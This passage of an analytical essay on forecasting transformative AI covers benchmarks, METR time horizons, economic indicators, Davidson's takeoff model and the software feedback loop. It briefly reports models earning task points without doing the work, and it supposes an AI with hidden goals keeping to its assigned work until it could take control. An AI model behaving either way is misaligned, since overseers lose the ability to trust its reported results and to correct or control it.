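| Economic value | Productivity, depth of adoption, national statistics | Not yet visible in aggregate statistics | Rapid growth in developers' revenue |
| Compute investment | Cost of training runs, and whether more compute still helps | $100 million to $1 billion per run | GPT-6 estimated at $500 million to $1 billion |
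| Security-sensitive abilities | Tests of hacking, biology and autonomous operation | Broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations | Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability |

At least two of the five descriptions were out of date within months. The one about ARC-AGI-2 was doubtful from the start, because another chapter of the same study lists a score of roughly 85% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on February 20, 2026.

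Sarma and colleagues would use the indicators to organize regular assessments, and they advise against having a certain score automatically trigger a certain policy. AI has already passed professional examinations, reached near-top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years and spread to consumers very quickly, yet policy did not change dramatically after any of these events. The researchers think this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what a result means once it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

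One recommended trigger for reconsidering a plan is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. Another is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would mean that plans based on long timelines need revising, without committing anyone to a particular action.

ARC-AGI-2 supports their caution. A government that had tied an emergency measure to a score of 80% would have had to act in February 2026 because of a puzzle test. But leaving the decision open lengthens the detection delay, because people then have to argue over what a sign means. If a sign becomes obvious only a few months before TAI, that argument could take up all the remaining time.

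### From near zero to solved

The speed at which models master new tests has become a problem in its own right:

| Test | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects | 43% (2020) | 86.4% (2023) | About 3 years |
| ARC-AGI-2: abstract puzzles | 3% (May 2025) | About 85% (February 2026) | 9 months |
| Remote Labor Index: paid freelance projects | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | About a year |
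| ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79%, or 100% with an adapted setup (November 2026) | 8 months |

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, people could solve all of its games, but every leading model scored below 1%. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, so the test also helps show whether a model can hypothesize about things it cannot see. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

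The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Those two models came out in September, so the best score roughly doubled in about two months.

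Scores like these seem to rise abruptly partly because they are limited to a range of 0 to 100. Fogelson and colleagues explain that such a score tends to follow an S-curve, so it barely moves near the bottom, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near the top. The odds of success are a steadier measure. A score of 2.5% means odds of about 0.026 to 1, and 41.3% means odds of about 0.70 to 1, so the odds grew roughly 27-fold in a year. If they grew 27-fold again, the score would reach 95%. If they had also grown that fast in the year before the test existed, the score in late 2024 would have been about 0.1%, which most people would have called zero. On this path, the score would rise from 0.1% to 95% in three years, with almost all of the visible change in the last two. But two points are too few to establish a curve, and the remaining projects may need abilities that improve more slowly.

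AI systems can therefore go from being far from passing a test to passing it between one annual review and the next. Sarma and colleagues conclude that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, and they suggest tracking several indicators in real time. Setting alarms at low scores would also help. On a smooth curve through the two results for the Remote Labor Index, an alarm at 10% would go off about eight months before one at 50%. Those extra months would be a large gain for an official whose usable time is close to zero, but the lower threshold would also produce more false alarms.

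False alarms are already common. Test designers usually choose tasks that current models fail, so a score near zero is weak evidence of how far away success is. Developers then work on whatever the test measures. ARC-AGI-3 went from unsolved to nearly solved in eight months without TAI arriving, and several earlier tests followed much the same course. A high score on any one new test is now likely whether or not TAI is near, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Rapid gains on many dissimilar tests at once, including tests that developers did not know about, would be much stronger evidence.

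### Time horizons, which have no top score

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has no upper limit because tasks can always be longer. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports that it rose from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that tracks METR's data, the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (95% interval 104 to 158 days), or grown about sevenfold a year.

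The measure has no upper limit in principle, but it is limited in practice by the difficulty of METR's tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR could hardly tell how much further it might go, and its interval for the model runs from 5 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis now affect the results too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. When reviewers checked runs that the software had scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, they judged at least 16% illegitimate, in some cases because the model had found a way to get the points without doing the work.

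As of October 2026, Metavert had no time horizon for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) name the problem in the title of METR's own November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

This uncertainty would make it hard to use the trigger that Sarma and colleagues propose, software projects lasting several weeks. Suppose that means 80 hours of work at 50% success. If models could handle 12 hours of work in February 2026 and that length doubles every 129 days, they would reach 80 hours in late January 2027. If they could already handle 66 hours, they would have reached 80 in March 2026, and if they could handle only 5, they would need until July 2027. Benjamin Todd, who founded the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that the best available models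 can handle 30 to 40 hours, which would mean they have not yet reached the trigger. But that estimate comes from Anthropic's internal index of capability, not from observing models on long tasks.

A tenfold increase in the horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models made most of the easier gains between GPT-4 and o1, when the horizon grew tenfold in 21 months. The next 18-fold gain was harder but took only 14 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon is near the middle of its interval, Fithian's correction makes recent progress look more impressive.

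A model's time horizon also depends on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. At 80% it was no better than older models. A model that fails half the time can still be very useful for work that is easy to check, such as finding a flaw in software. The 80% figure is a better guide for work where errors are harmful and hard to notice, though even that may be too generous.

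### Do tests say anything about open-ended work?

A program can check the result of every METR task. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that performance on the tasks is therefore almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. METR acknowledges most of the differences Witkin lists between the tasks and real work. The tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, few limit the resources a model may use, and few penalize a mistake severely. Lee adds that in real workplaces the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

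The strong form of the objection, that success at checkable tasks doesn't help predict success at other work, is wrong. If it were right, scores on the Remote Labor Index should have stayed near zero while the benchmarks climbed. That seemed to be happening in October 2025, when GPT-5 could already do three-hour software tasks half the time but the best agent completed only one freelance project in 40 to a professional standard. A year later the best agent completed two in five, so skill at checkable tasks came a year or so before skill at much less checkable ones.

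A weaker form still holds, because a freelance project is easier to hand over than a job. The client has already defined the project, and the worker delivers something that a judge can compare with a professional's version. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

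Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the most detailed case that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. Using data OpenAI and Google released about their internal tasks, Naam estimates that their models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths Naam extrapolates from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer.

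Some of that gap comes from the unit of measurement. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten would leave a three- or fourfold gap, or seven to nine months of progress at a doubling every 129 days. Without that adjustment, the gap would be a little under two years.

That calculation assumes that performance on real work improves as fast as performance on benchmarks, which Naam denies. OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests faster progress on longer tasks. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded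 more often in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the task length they could manage at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

Both findings can be true if agents are getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor, calling Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Sarma and colleagues explain that such jaggedness makes the remaining distance to AGI hard to judge, because a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close or very far, depending on what the other 20% requires.

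As warnings, benchmarks are best read as an early and optimistic sign of what AI will soon do at work. AI seems to succeed on benchmarks between several months and two years before it can do similar tasks at work, and nobody knows whether that gap will be the same for the hardest work, such as deciding which research is worth doing.

### Why output moves late, and what moves sooner

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued in the 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic statistics would change too late to serve as a warning. They seem to avoid the problems above because they record what AI has actually changed. But in Kokotajlo's view, the most important point is when people can no longer steer how AI turns out, and that could come before growth in world output speeds up at all. A company might use its best system mainly to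 design a better one, or someone might use AI to win a conflict or break into critical computers, without AI having raised GDP much beforehand.

Davidson's arithmetic supports Kokotajlo. It implies that automating 1% of the world's cognitive tasks would add only half a percent to world output. If adoption took three years, annual growth would be less than 0.2 percentage points higher during that time, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Reaching Davidson's 20% mark would add about 10% to world output, which would be unmistakable, but only after firms had put the systems to use. GDP is therefore a late indicator, and normal growth is not a reason to think TAI is far away.

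Revenue and employment are better warning signs than benchmarks because they are harder to game. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded a mathematics test, FrontierMath, and had access to most of its problems, and that the contributing mathematicians knew about neither. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of one of its models to a public ranking. In one study of MMLU, GPT-4 could correctly guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, a sign that it may have seen the questions during training. It is much harder to fool thousands of firms into paying for work they then have to use. Their payments also cover the messy, open-ended tasks that benchmarks leave out.

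Revenue also reflects AI's effects sooner than GDP does. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, while aggregate statistics showed no effect of AI. But low prices or a fashion for AI can inflate revenue, and chip shortages can hold it down. Employment responds more slowly, since firms often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. The effects of a recession on employment can also look like automation for a year or more.

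This slowness matters less for labor policy than for security measures, because labor policy can follow observed effects on jobs and wages. But Sarma and colleagues concede that job losses could come too suddenly for a gradual response if AI quickly automated a wide range of work.

Better revenue statistics would still miss a system that its developer uses only internally, because no customer pays for it. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and this use brought in no revenue.

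## How long from near-transformative to transformative AI: models based on compute

Davidson's model estimates the time between the 20% mark and full automation, the point at which AI could readily take over every cognitive task. TAI would probably arrive before then, since AI that could do most of the world's paid work would already pass Karnofsky's test. The model's figures therefore somewhat overstate how long people would have before TAI if they recognized that AI had passed the 20% mark.

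The basic calculation divides a distance by a speed:

**Interval = gap ÷ speed**

The gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train the stronger AI than the weaker one. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run. In orders of magnitude per year, the growth rates of its three components add up:

**Speed = growth in software efficiency + growth in FLOP per dollar + growth in spending on the largest run**

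The model treats better software as equivalent to more compute, so it assumes that some amount of compute, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough for full automation even with the ideas of 2020. The model also leaves out data, which may be harder to increase.

### How wide the gap is

Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, so full automation would take 10,000 times the effective compute of the 20% mark. Anything from one to eight seemed possible, because the evidence is indirect:

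- **Earlier models.** GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's. Davidson guesses that two more improvements that large would cross the gap, and 300 × 300 is about five orders of magnitude.
- **Brains.** Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. If that held much further, a brain ten times larger would gain 120 points, which seems like enough. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, or two orders of magnitude.
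- **Long tasks.** AI might learn a fifth of all tasks from feedback within seconds but need feedback after weeks or months for the rest. In that case the gap would exceed five orders of magnitude.
- **Tangled jobs.** The tasks in a job depend on one another, so an AI that could take over a fifth of them without much reorganisation might be nearly able to take over the whole job. That suggests a narrower gap.

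The comparison with brains is weak because it ranks all minds on one scale, while AI is far better at some tasks than at others. Davidson makes this point in a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. People may have automated over 80% of the cognitive work done in 1700, most of it in farming, with machines that could never have done the rest. AI might likewise take over a fifth of today's work by methods that cannot automate the remainder. The 2026 models complete two in five freelance projects but do not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Such uneven abilities fit a wide gap better than a narrow one.

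### Eight years without help from AI

Davidson assumes that investment speeds up once AI could automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, when companies and governments "wake up" to its value. From then on, the components grow as follows, ignoring any work that AI itself does:

| What grows | Assumed growth | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | Doubles every 2.2 years | 0.14 |
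| FLOP per dollar | Doubles every 3 years at first, then faster | 0.10 |
| World spending on AI compute | Doubles every 3 years | 0.10 |
| Largest run's share of the world's AI compute | Roughly doubles every year, up to a limit | 0.31 |

Davidson writes that the last of these would triple each year, but the calculation uses a continuous growth rate of 72%, which is close to doubling each year. The four rates add up to 0.65. Davidson gives the total as about 0.7, falling to about 0.4 once the largest run cannot take a greater share of the chips.

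In the best-guess case, using a larger share of the world's chips in one run covers one of the four orders of magnitude in the gap. The other three come from better software, better chips and more spending, which together add 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so they take 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 years, or roughly eight. The average over the whole gap is about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year.

### How AI shortens the interval

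The full model represents investment in more detail and adds bottlenecks that the simple calculation leaves out, which lengthens the interval to about 12 years. When the model also includes AI doing part of the research, the interval drops to about five years.

Suppose that AI takes over half the tasks in a research project. The researchers can now put all their time into the other half and get twice as much of it done. If the AI at least keeps pace on its own half, the project goes twice as fast. It may go faster still, because a company can run many more copies of an AI than it has staff, but the tasks that only people can do limit the gain. If AI does a share *x* of the tasks, Davidson's estimate of the increase in output lies between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)<sup>3</sup>:

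| Share of tasks done by AI | Smallest increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

These are immediate gains, and they shrink as the easier discoveries run out. The exponent of 3 comes from a guess about how strongly unautomated tasks hold back the rest. The model treats the need for chips to run experiments as a separate limit on research. Even so, progress speeds up throughout the interval and is much faster in its last years than in its first.

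All these inputs are uncertain, so Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn values. The median interval was 2.9 years, shorter than in the best-guess case for two reasons. First, some draws combined a low requirement for full automation with a wide gap, which would mean AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of R&D. Davidson replaced these draws, which reduced the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the interval to about four years. Second, the draws allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work, so AI could be doing much more than 20% of that research by the time it could do 20% of work in general. This removed about another year.

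| Interval in years | 10th percentile | 20th | Median | 80th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's results | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 12.5 |
| Davidson's own judgment | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 20 |

Davidson's own range is wider at both ends. Its short end allows for a sudden jump in ability that the model cannot represent, and its long end for delays in gathering data, putting AI to work and moving people to new tasks.

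In the first section's invented example, officials took 8 months to accept a sign, and their response took another 18 months to take effect. If the 20% mark were the sign, their response would take effect with 9 months to spare at the median interval of 35 months, but a year too late at the 20th percentile.

### Why easier TAI would come with less warning

In the model, the interval depends most on how much compute full automation requires. A lower requirement brings TAI closer and shortens the warning before it. If full automation needs only three orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest run so far, and AI is still short of the 20% mark, then the gap between that mark and full automation must be less than three orders of magnitude.

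The second reason is that developers can move more of the chips that already exist into one run. In 2023 the largest run used such a small part of the world's AI compute that its share could have grown 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Davidson expected that by 2030 it could grow only 10- to 100-fold. If TAI is easy, AI reaches the 20% mark while the share can still grow a lot, so developers can cross a narrow gap mainly by moving chips, without waiting for new factories or better chips. Davidson estimates that this would cross a gap of two orders of magnitude in two to three years, even without AI speeding up the research.

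Davidson's central estimate is that full automation would take 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Many people think that is too high, so the post also gives probabilities for a median of 10<sup>31</sup>:

| Chance that the interval is under | Median requirement of 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP | Median requirement of 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
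| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

When Davidson reran the simulations with the lower requirement, the median interval fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. Intervals longer than ten years were hard to produce unless the requirement was at least 10<sup>38</sup>.

Developers could still move many more chips into a single training run. The 100,000 chips that trained GPT-6 were equal to about 250,000 H100s, a little over 1% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. Davidson expected the largest run to use about 10% within a few years of the wake-up, which would now mean a run eight times larger. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had about seven times as much compute as it used for GPT-6, so it could have gained most of an order of magnitude by pausing its experiments and cutting off its customers. This increase would not have shown up in chip purchases, and it might cover most of the gap between near-transformative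 and transformative AI if that gap is narrow.

Some people conclude that doing very large runs early is safer because it leaves little room for a sudden increase later. Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, objects that this works only if TAI stays out of reach during the "ramp-up", the period when spending can still rise quickly. If TAI arrives during the ramp-up, larger runs now will mostly bring it forward without giving more warning. Gloor thinks nobody should be confident enough in a later arrival to rely on it. Slowing down too late would be an irreversible mistake, while doing so too early might cause little harm.

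A wider gap would give more warning, but it would also bring TAI forward. For a fixed requirement, a wider gap means that AI useful for research arrives earlier and speeds up the remaining work. In Davidson's model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten the interval by two years delays TAI by three years and the 20% mark by five. People would then have more time before TAI, but less of that time would come after a clear sign.

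### Gradual need not mean slow

Forecasters used to argue whether takeoff would be "slow" or "fast", often without defining the terms. According to AI Impacts' summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. Davidson's three-year takeoff is moderate by that standard.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed based on economic output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He reasoned that powerful AI should come before very powerful AI, and should already have made the economy grow much faster than usual by the time very powerful AI arrives.

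A world can pass this test and still change at a frightening speed. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows this with a simple case, in which AI can replace people at any task and AI output triples every year. In the following version, human output stays at 100:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
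| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between years 0 and 4, and would more than double if ordinary growth in human output were included. The first one-year doubling comes only in year 5, so this counts as slow under Christiano's test. Yet AI's share of the economy grows from about 1% to half in four years and three quarters in five. In year 1, AI's contribution would be easy to mistake for a good year of ordinary economic growth.

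If AI output grew fivefold a year instead, the one-year doubling would come first and the takeoff would count as fast, so the two labels differ less than their names suggest. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in the year to the first half of 2026, but one company's sales are a poor measure of total AI output, and growth this fast from a small base rarely lasts.

Davidson reaches a similar conclusion from the inputs to AI development, estimating that even without a sudden jump, there is about a 15% chance that the interval is less than a year and a 60% chance that it is less than five years. Progress can therefore be continuous and still too fast for institutions that take years to act.

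### The case for an abrupt jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, thinks the whole idea of a gradual rise is mistaken. He and Christiano debated it at length in 2021, starting from the essay in which Christiano proposed the test.

Christiano's main argument is that developers have a financial incentive to build weaker systems first. If someone can raise a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much to train a somewhat weaker one, which would still have earned enormous profits. Developers are always looking for useful systems, so they are unlikely to miss all of those between a modest AI and an overwhelming one.

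Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems will come first but denies that their effects will be proportionate. The first nuclear reactor was close to sustaining a chain reaction an hour before it could. If each neutron in a reactor leads on average to 0.999 new ones, only about one in 22,000 is left after 10,000 rounds, but if it leads to 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. A 0.2% change in the design can therefore determine whether the reaction dies out or grows. He expects AI that improves AI to have a similar threshold.

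The two also disagree about what human evolution shows. Chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment that people have, but far less than a tenth of their effect on the world. Yudkowsky takes this to show that a small change in design can open up many fields at once. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build things, so there was no pressure toward useful intermediate steps, while AI developers look for exactly those. Yudkowsky replies that a different search process may take a different path, but nobody has shown that the path will be smooth.

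Regulation and habit could also make the visible change more abrupt. Yudkowsky points out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time went on approval and production. Better AI would save little time until it could get around the bureaucracy. Yudkowsky therefore expects world output to stay on its usual trend until shortly before everything changes.

Since 2021 developers have sold a long series of gradually improving models, each useful enough to pay for larger ones, which fits Christiano's view of how AI's abilities would grow. But in early 2026 AI still had no visible effect on aggregate economic statistics, which fits Yudkowsky's view of economic output. Neither observation tests their main disagreement, which is about what happens close to TAI.

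Davidson gives about a 6% chance to a large jump near human level, meaning a single step equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. AI took decades to go from beginner to champion at chess, checkers and Go, which suggests that it need not cross the human range suddenly. But it could cross the range that matters for jobs faster, because that range includes only people good enough to be paid, and because developers of game-playing programs had far less money. If Yudkowsky is right, the 20% mark might come only weeks before TAI or not be recognizable at all. Anyone relying on that mark as a warning should give this possibility at least a small probability.

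### Growth in ability and growth in effect

Davidson's interval measures what AI *could* readily do, not how fast it changes the world. If AI does what people want, Davidson expects it to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years, but expects its actual use to take about ten years to spread from 20% of tasks to more than 95%. New technologies usually spread slowly, workers and firms will resist their own replacement, and people should be cautious about handing decisions to machines even when the evidence looks good.

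The model leaves out these delays, so its forecasts of economic growth are too high. Five years before full automation, world output in the median simulation is doubling every 8.4 years, and two years before, it is doubling every 2.4 years. Real growth would probably be much slower, and an observer waiting for growth this fast would get much less warning than one would expect from the model.

AI's effects could sometimes catch up with its capabilities suddenly. A developer may prefer to use its best AI to build a better one, and release the result only when those improvements slow down. Customers would then receive several generations of progress at once. An AI with goals of its own might also keep to its assigned work until it could take control. People's decisions about where to use it would limit its effects only until then.

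Davidson puts about a 15% chance on AI becoming able to disempower humanity before it adds $3 trillion a year to world output, not counting its work on AI research. That corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks. Davidson doesn't put the chance higher because he expects AI would have to be able to do at least 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably over 85%, before it could take control, and because companies train AI to do profitable work rather than to seize power.

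One of Davidson's other reasons has weakened since 2023. Davidson thought AI that could do all cognitive work was unlikely by 2030, and that AI might already be adding $3 trillion a year to output by then. Many forecasters now expect such AI around 2030 or earlier, but Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was only about 1/65 of $3 trillion. Although that revenue is only part of what AI adds to output, 15% now looks low.

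In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations will set the speed at which society changes. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs will still have to go through clinical trials that take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to know which trials could safely be shortened, perhaps by testing on computer models, and which rules need to change.

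Two of them had made the broader argument in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

Davidson's figure of ten years for deployment is close to this view. But Davidson thinks AI far more capable than people could itself shorten the delays, for example by honestly persuading regulators that it can cure diseases. Kapoor and colleagues criticize the belief that superintelligence will easily overcome such obstacles, which they say many heads of AI companies hold. They also doubt that current AI can do the research needed to produce superintelligence. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by leading AI agents, which they take as evidence of a growing gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and on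 open-ended work. If they are right about research, the model's drop from 12 years to five is too large.

### The model after three years

The full set of simulations gave 2043 as the median year in which AI could automate all cognitive tasks, with a 10% chance that it would happen before mid-2029. As mentioned earlier, putting measured growth rates into the model gives 2030. Astral Codex Ten's comparison, which combines Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions, shows where the difference comes from:

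| Yearly growth | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Physical compute in the largest run | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The error in physical compute came largely from ignoring that training runs would get longer.

Faster growth in effective compute brings TAI sooner and also shortens the interval between near-transformative AI and TAI. Effective compute takes about seven years to grow by four orders of magnitude at 3.6-fold a year, and a little under four years at 10.7-fold. If AI's help again cut the time by a factor of 2.5, the interval at the faster rate would be about a year and a half, less than the 26 months that the officials in the example needed.

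Effective compute has grown more slowly of late. Physical compute in the largest known training run hardly increased between Grok 4 in July 2025 and GPT-6 in September 2026, so effective compute grew mainly through software, by about threefold a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude. That is close to the 0.5 in Davidson's simple calculation, and at that rate a gap of four orders of magnitude would again take about eight years to close without AI's help. But a single run on the 400,000 chips that Nvidia's chief executive has mentioned could make up most of the lost growth.

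Investment also took off sooner than the model assumed. Davidson expected this to happen when AI could automate 6% of cognitive tasks, but the boom was well under way while AI revenue was still far below the value of automating even 1%. In the model, world spending on AI compute doubles every three years after it takes off. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. If compute per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, spending on those chips is doubling in a little over a year.

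This early spending has a mixed effect on the warning because it brings TAI closer but leaves less room for a sudden increase in training compute later. If developers have already moved most of the available chips into their largest runs when AI reaches the 20% mark, further progress to TAI will depend on better software and newly built chips. Developers have not done this so far, since GPT-6 uses only about 1% of the world's AI compute.

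Where today's AI falls within the interval is even less certain. Matching GPT-6's training run with 2020 algorithms would take roughly 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. In Davidson's best-guess case, the 20% mark is at 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, and effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year would reach it in a little over two years. If full automation needs only 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, the same growth gets there in about 16 months, and AI has already passed the 20% mark unless the gap between that mark and full automation is narrower than 1.4 orders of magnitude. The interval might already have begun, but the evidence available to outsiders is too poor to tell.

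## When AI speeds up AI research: progress without new compute

Most of the signs discussed so far depend on hardware, but a company can improve its algorithms without buying more. If a developer's AI began finding better algorithms quickly, the developer could get much stronger models from the chips it already had, while its chip purchases and the size of its training runs stayed on trend.

The process that might cause this is the software feedback loop:

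1. A developer trains a model that can do some of the work of AI research, such as writing code or running experiments.
2. It runs many copies of the model on its existing chips, alongside its human researchers.
3. They find improvements, such as training methods that need less compute, better training data or faster code.
4. The developer uses these to build a model that is better at research or cheaper to run, and returns to step 2.

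Davidson's 2023 model includes both this loop and growth in chips and spending. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) covers only the software part, because a developer can use a new algorithm almost at once, while new chips take years to design and make. Chan's co-authors include Davidson and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

One estimate suggests that OpenAI's chips could run about 20 million AI researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The chips can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day, and on a test of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as a researcher's working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's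 models. It also uses all the chips that now serve OpenAI's customers, and diverting them would be one of the more visible warning signs. But a tenth of the chips could run about two million AI researchers, and outsiders might not notice the change.

### When more researchers mean faster progress

A larger research force doesn't guarantee faster progress, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Whether the added effort outweighs the rising difficulty depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once.

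Suppose that AI does all the research. Doubling the quality of the software lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, which doubles research effort. If *r* is exactly 1, this just offsets the growing difficulty, and the next doubling takes as long as the last. If *r* is above 1, each doubling is faster than the one before and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, each is slower and progress fades. In the simplest version of the model:

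**Length of a doubling = length of the previous one × 2<sup>1−r</sup>**

The first doubling in the table takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency that Chan, Winter and colleagues use. Nine doublings improve the software 512-fold.

| *r* | Second doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.5 months | 24 months | 8.9 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
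| 1.2 | 3.9 months | 1.5 months | 2.1 years |
| 1.4 | 3.4 months | 2 weeks | 1.4 years |
| 1.9 | 2.4 months | 1 day | 10 months |

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan, Winter and colleagues used averages from that work, which correspond to an *r* of about 1.4, to calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

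That result holds only if AI already does all AI research, *r* stays at its past level and no other bottleneck appears. It also depends on the starting speed. If algorithms double in efficiency every 4.5 months, they improve more than sixfold a year, which is near the fast end of the estimates discussed earlier. If they improve threefold a year instead, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the tenfold speed-up takes almost two and a half years.

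The formula also fails if extended far enough. If each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months, a point reached only about two months after the pace has risen tenfold. Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible and that *r* must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much progress would happen before then.

Even the past value of *r* is uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and the first two include values below 1, at which progress would fade. The estimates may be too high, because algorithms and compute grew together, and some of the gains credited to better algorithms may have needed the extra chips. They may also be too low, because most leave out improvements in post-training and treat a more capable model as equivalent to a larger number of researchers,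 although no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one exceptional one.

### What could slow the loop

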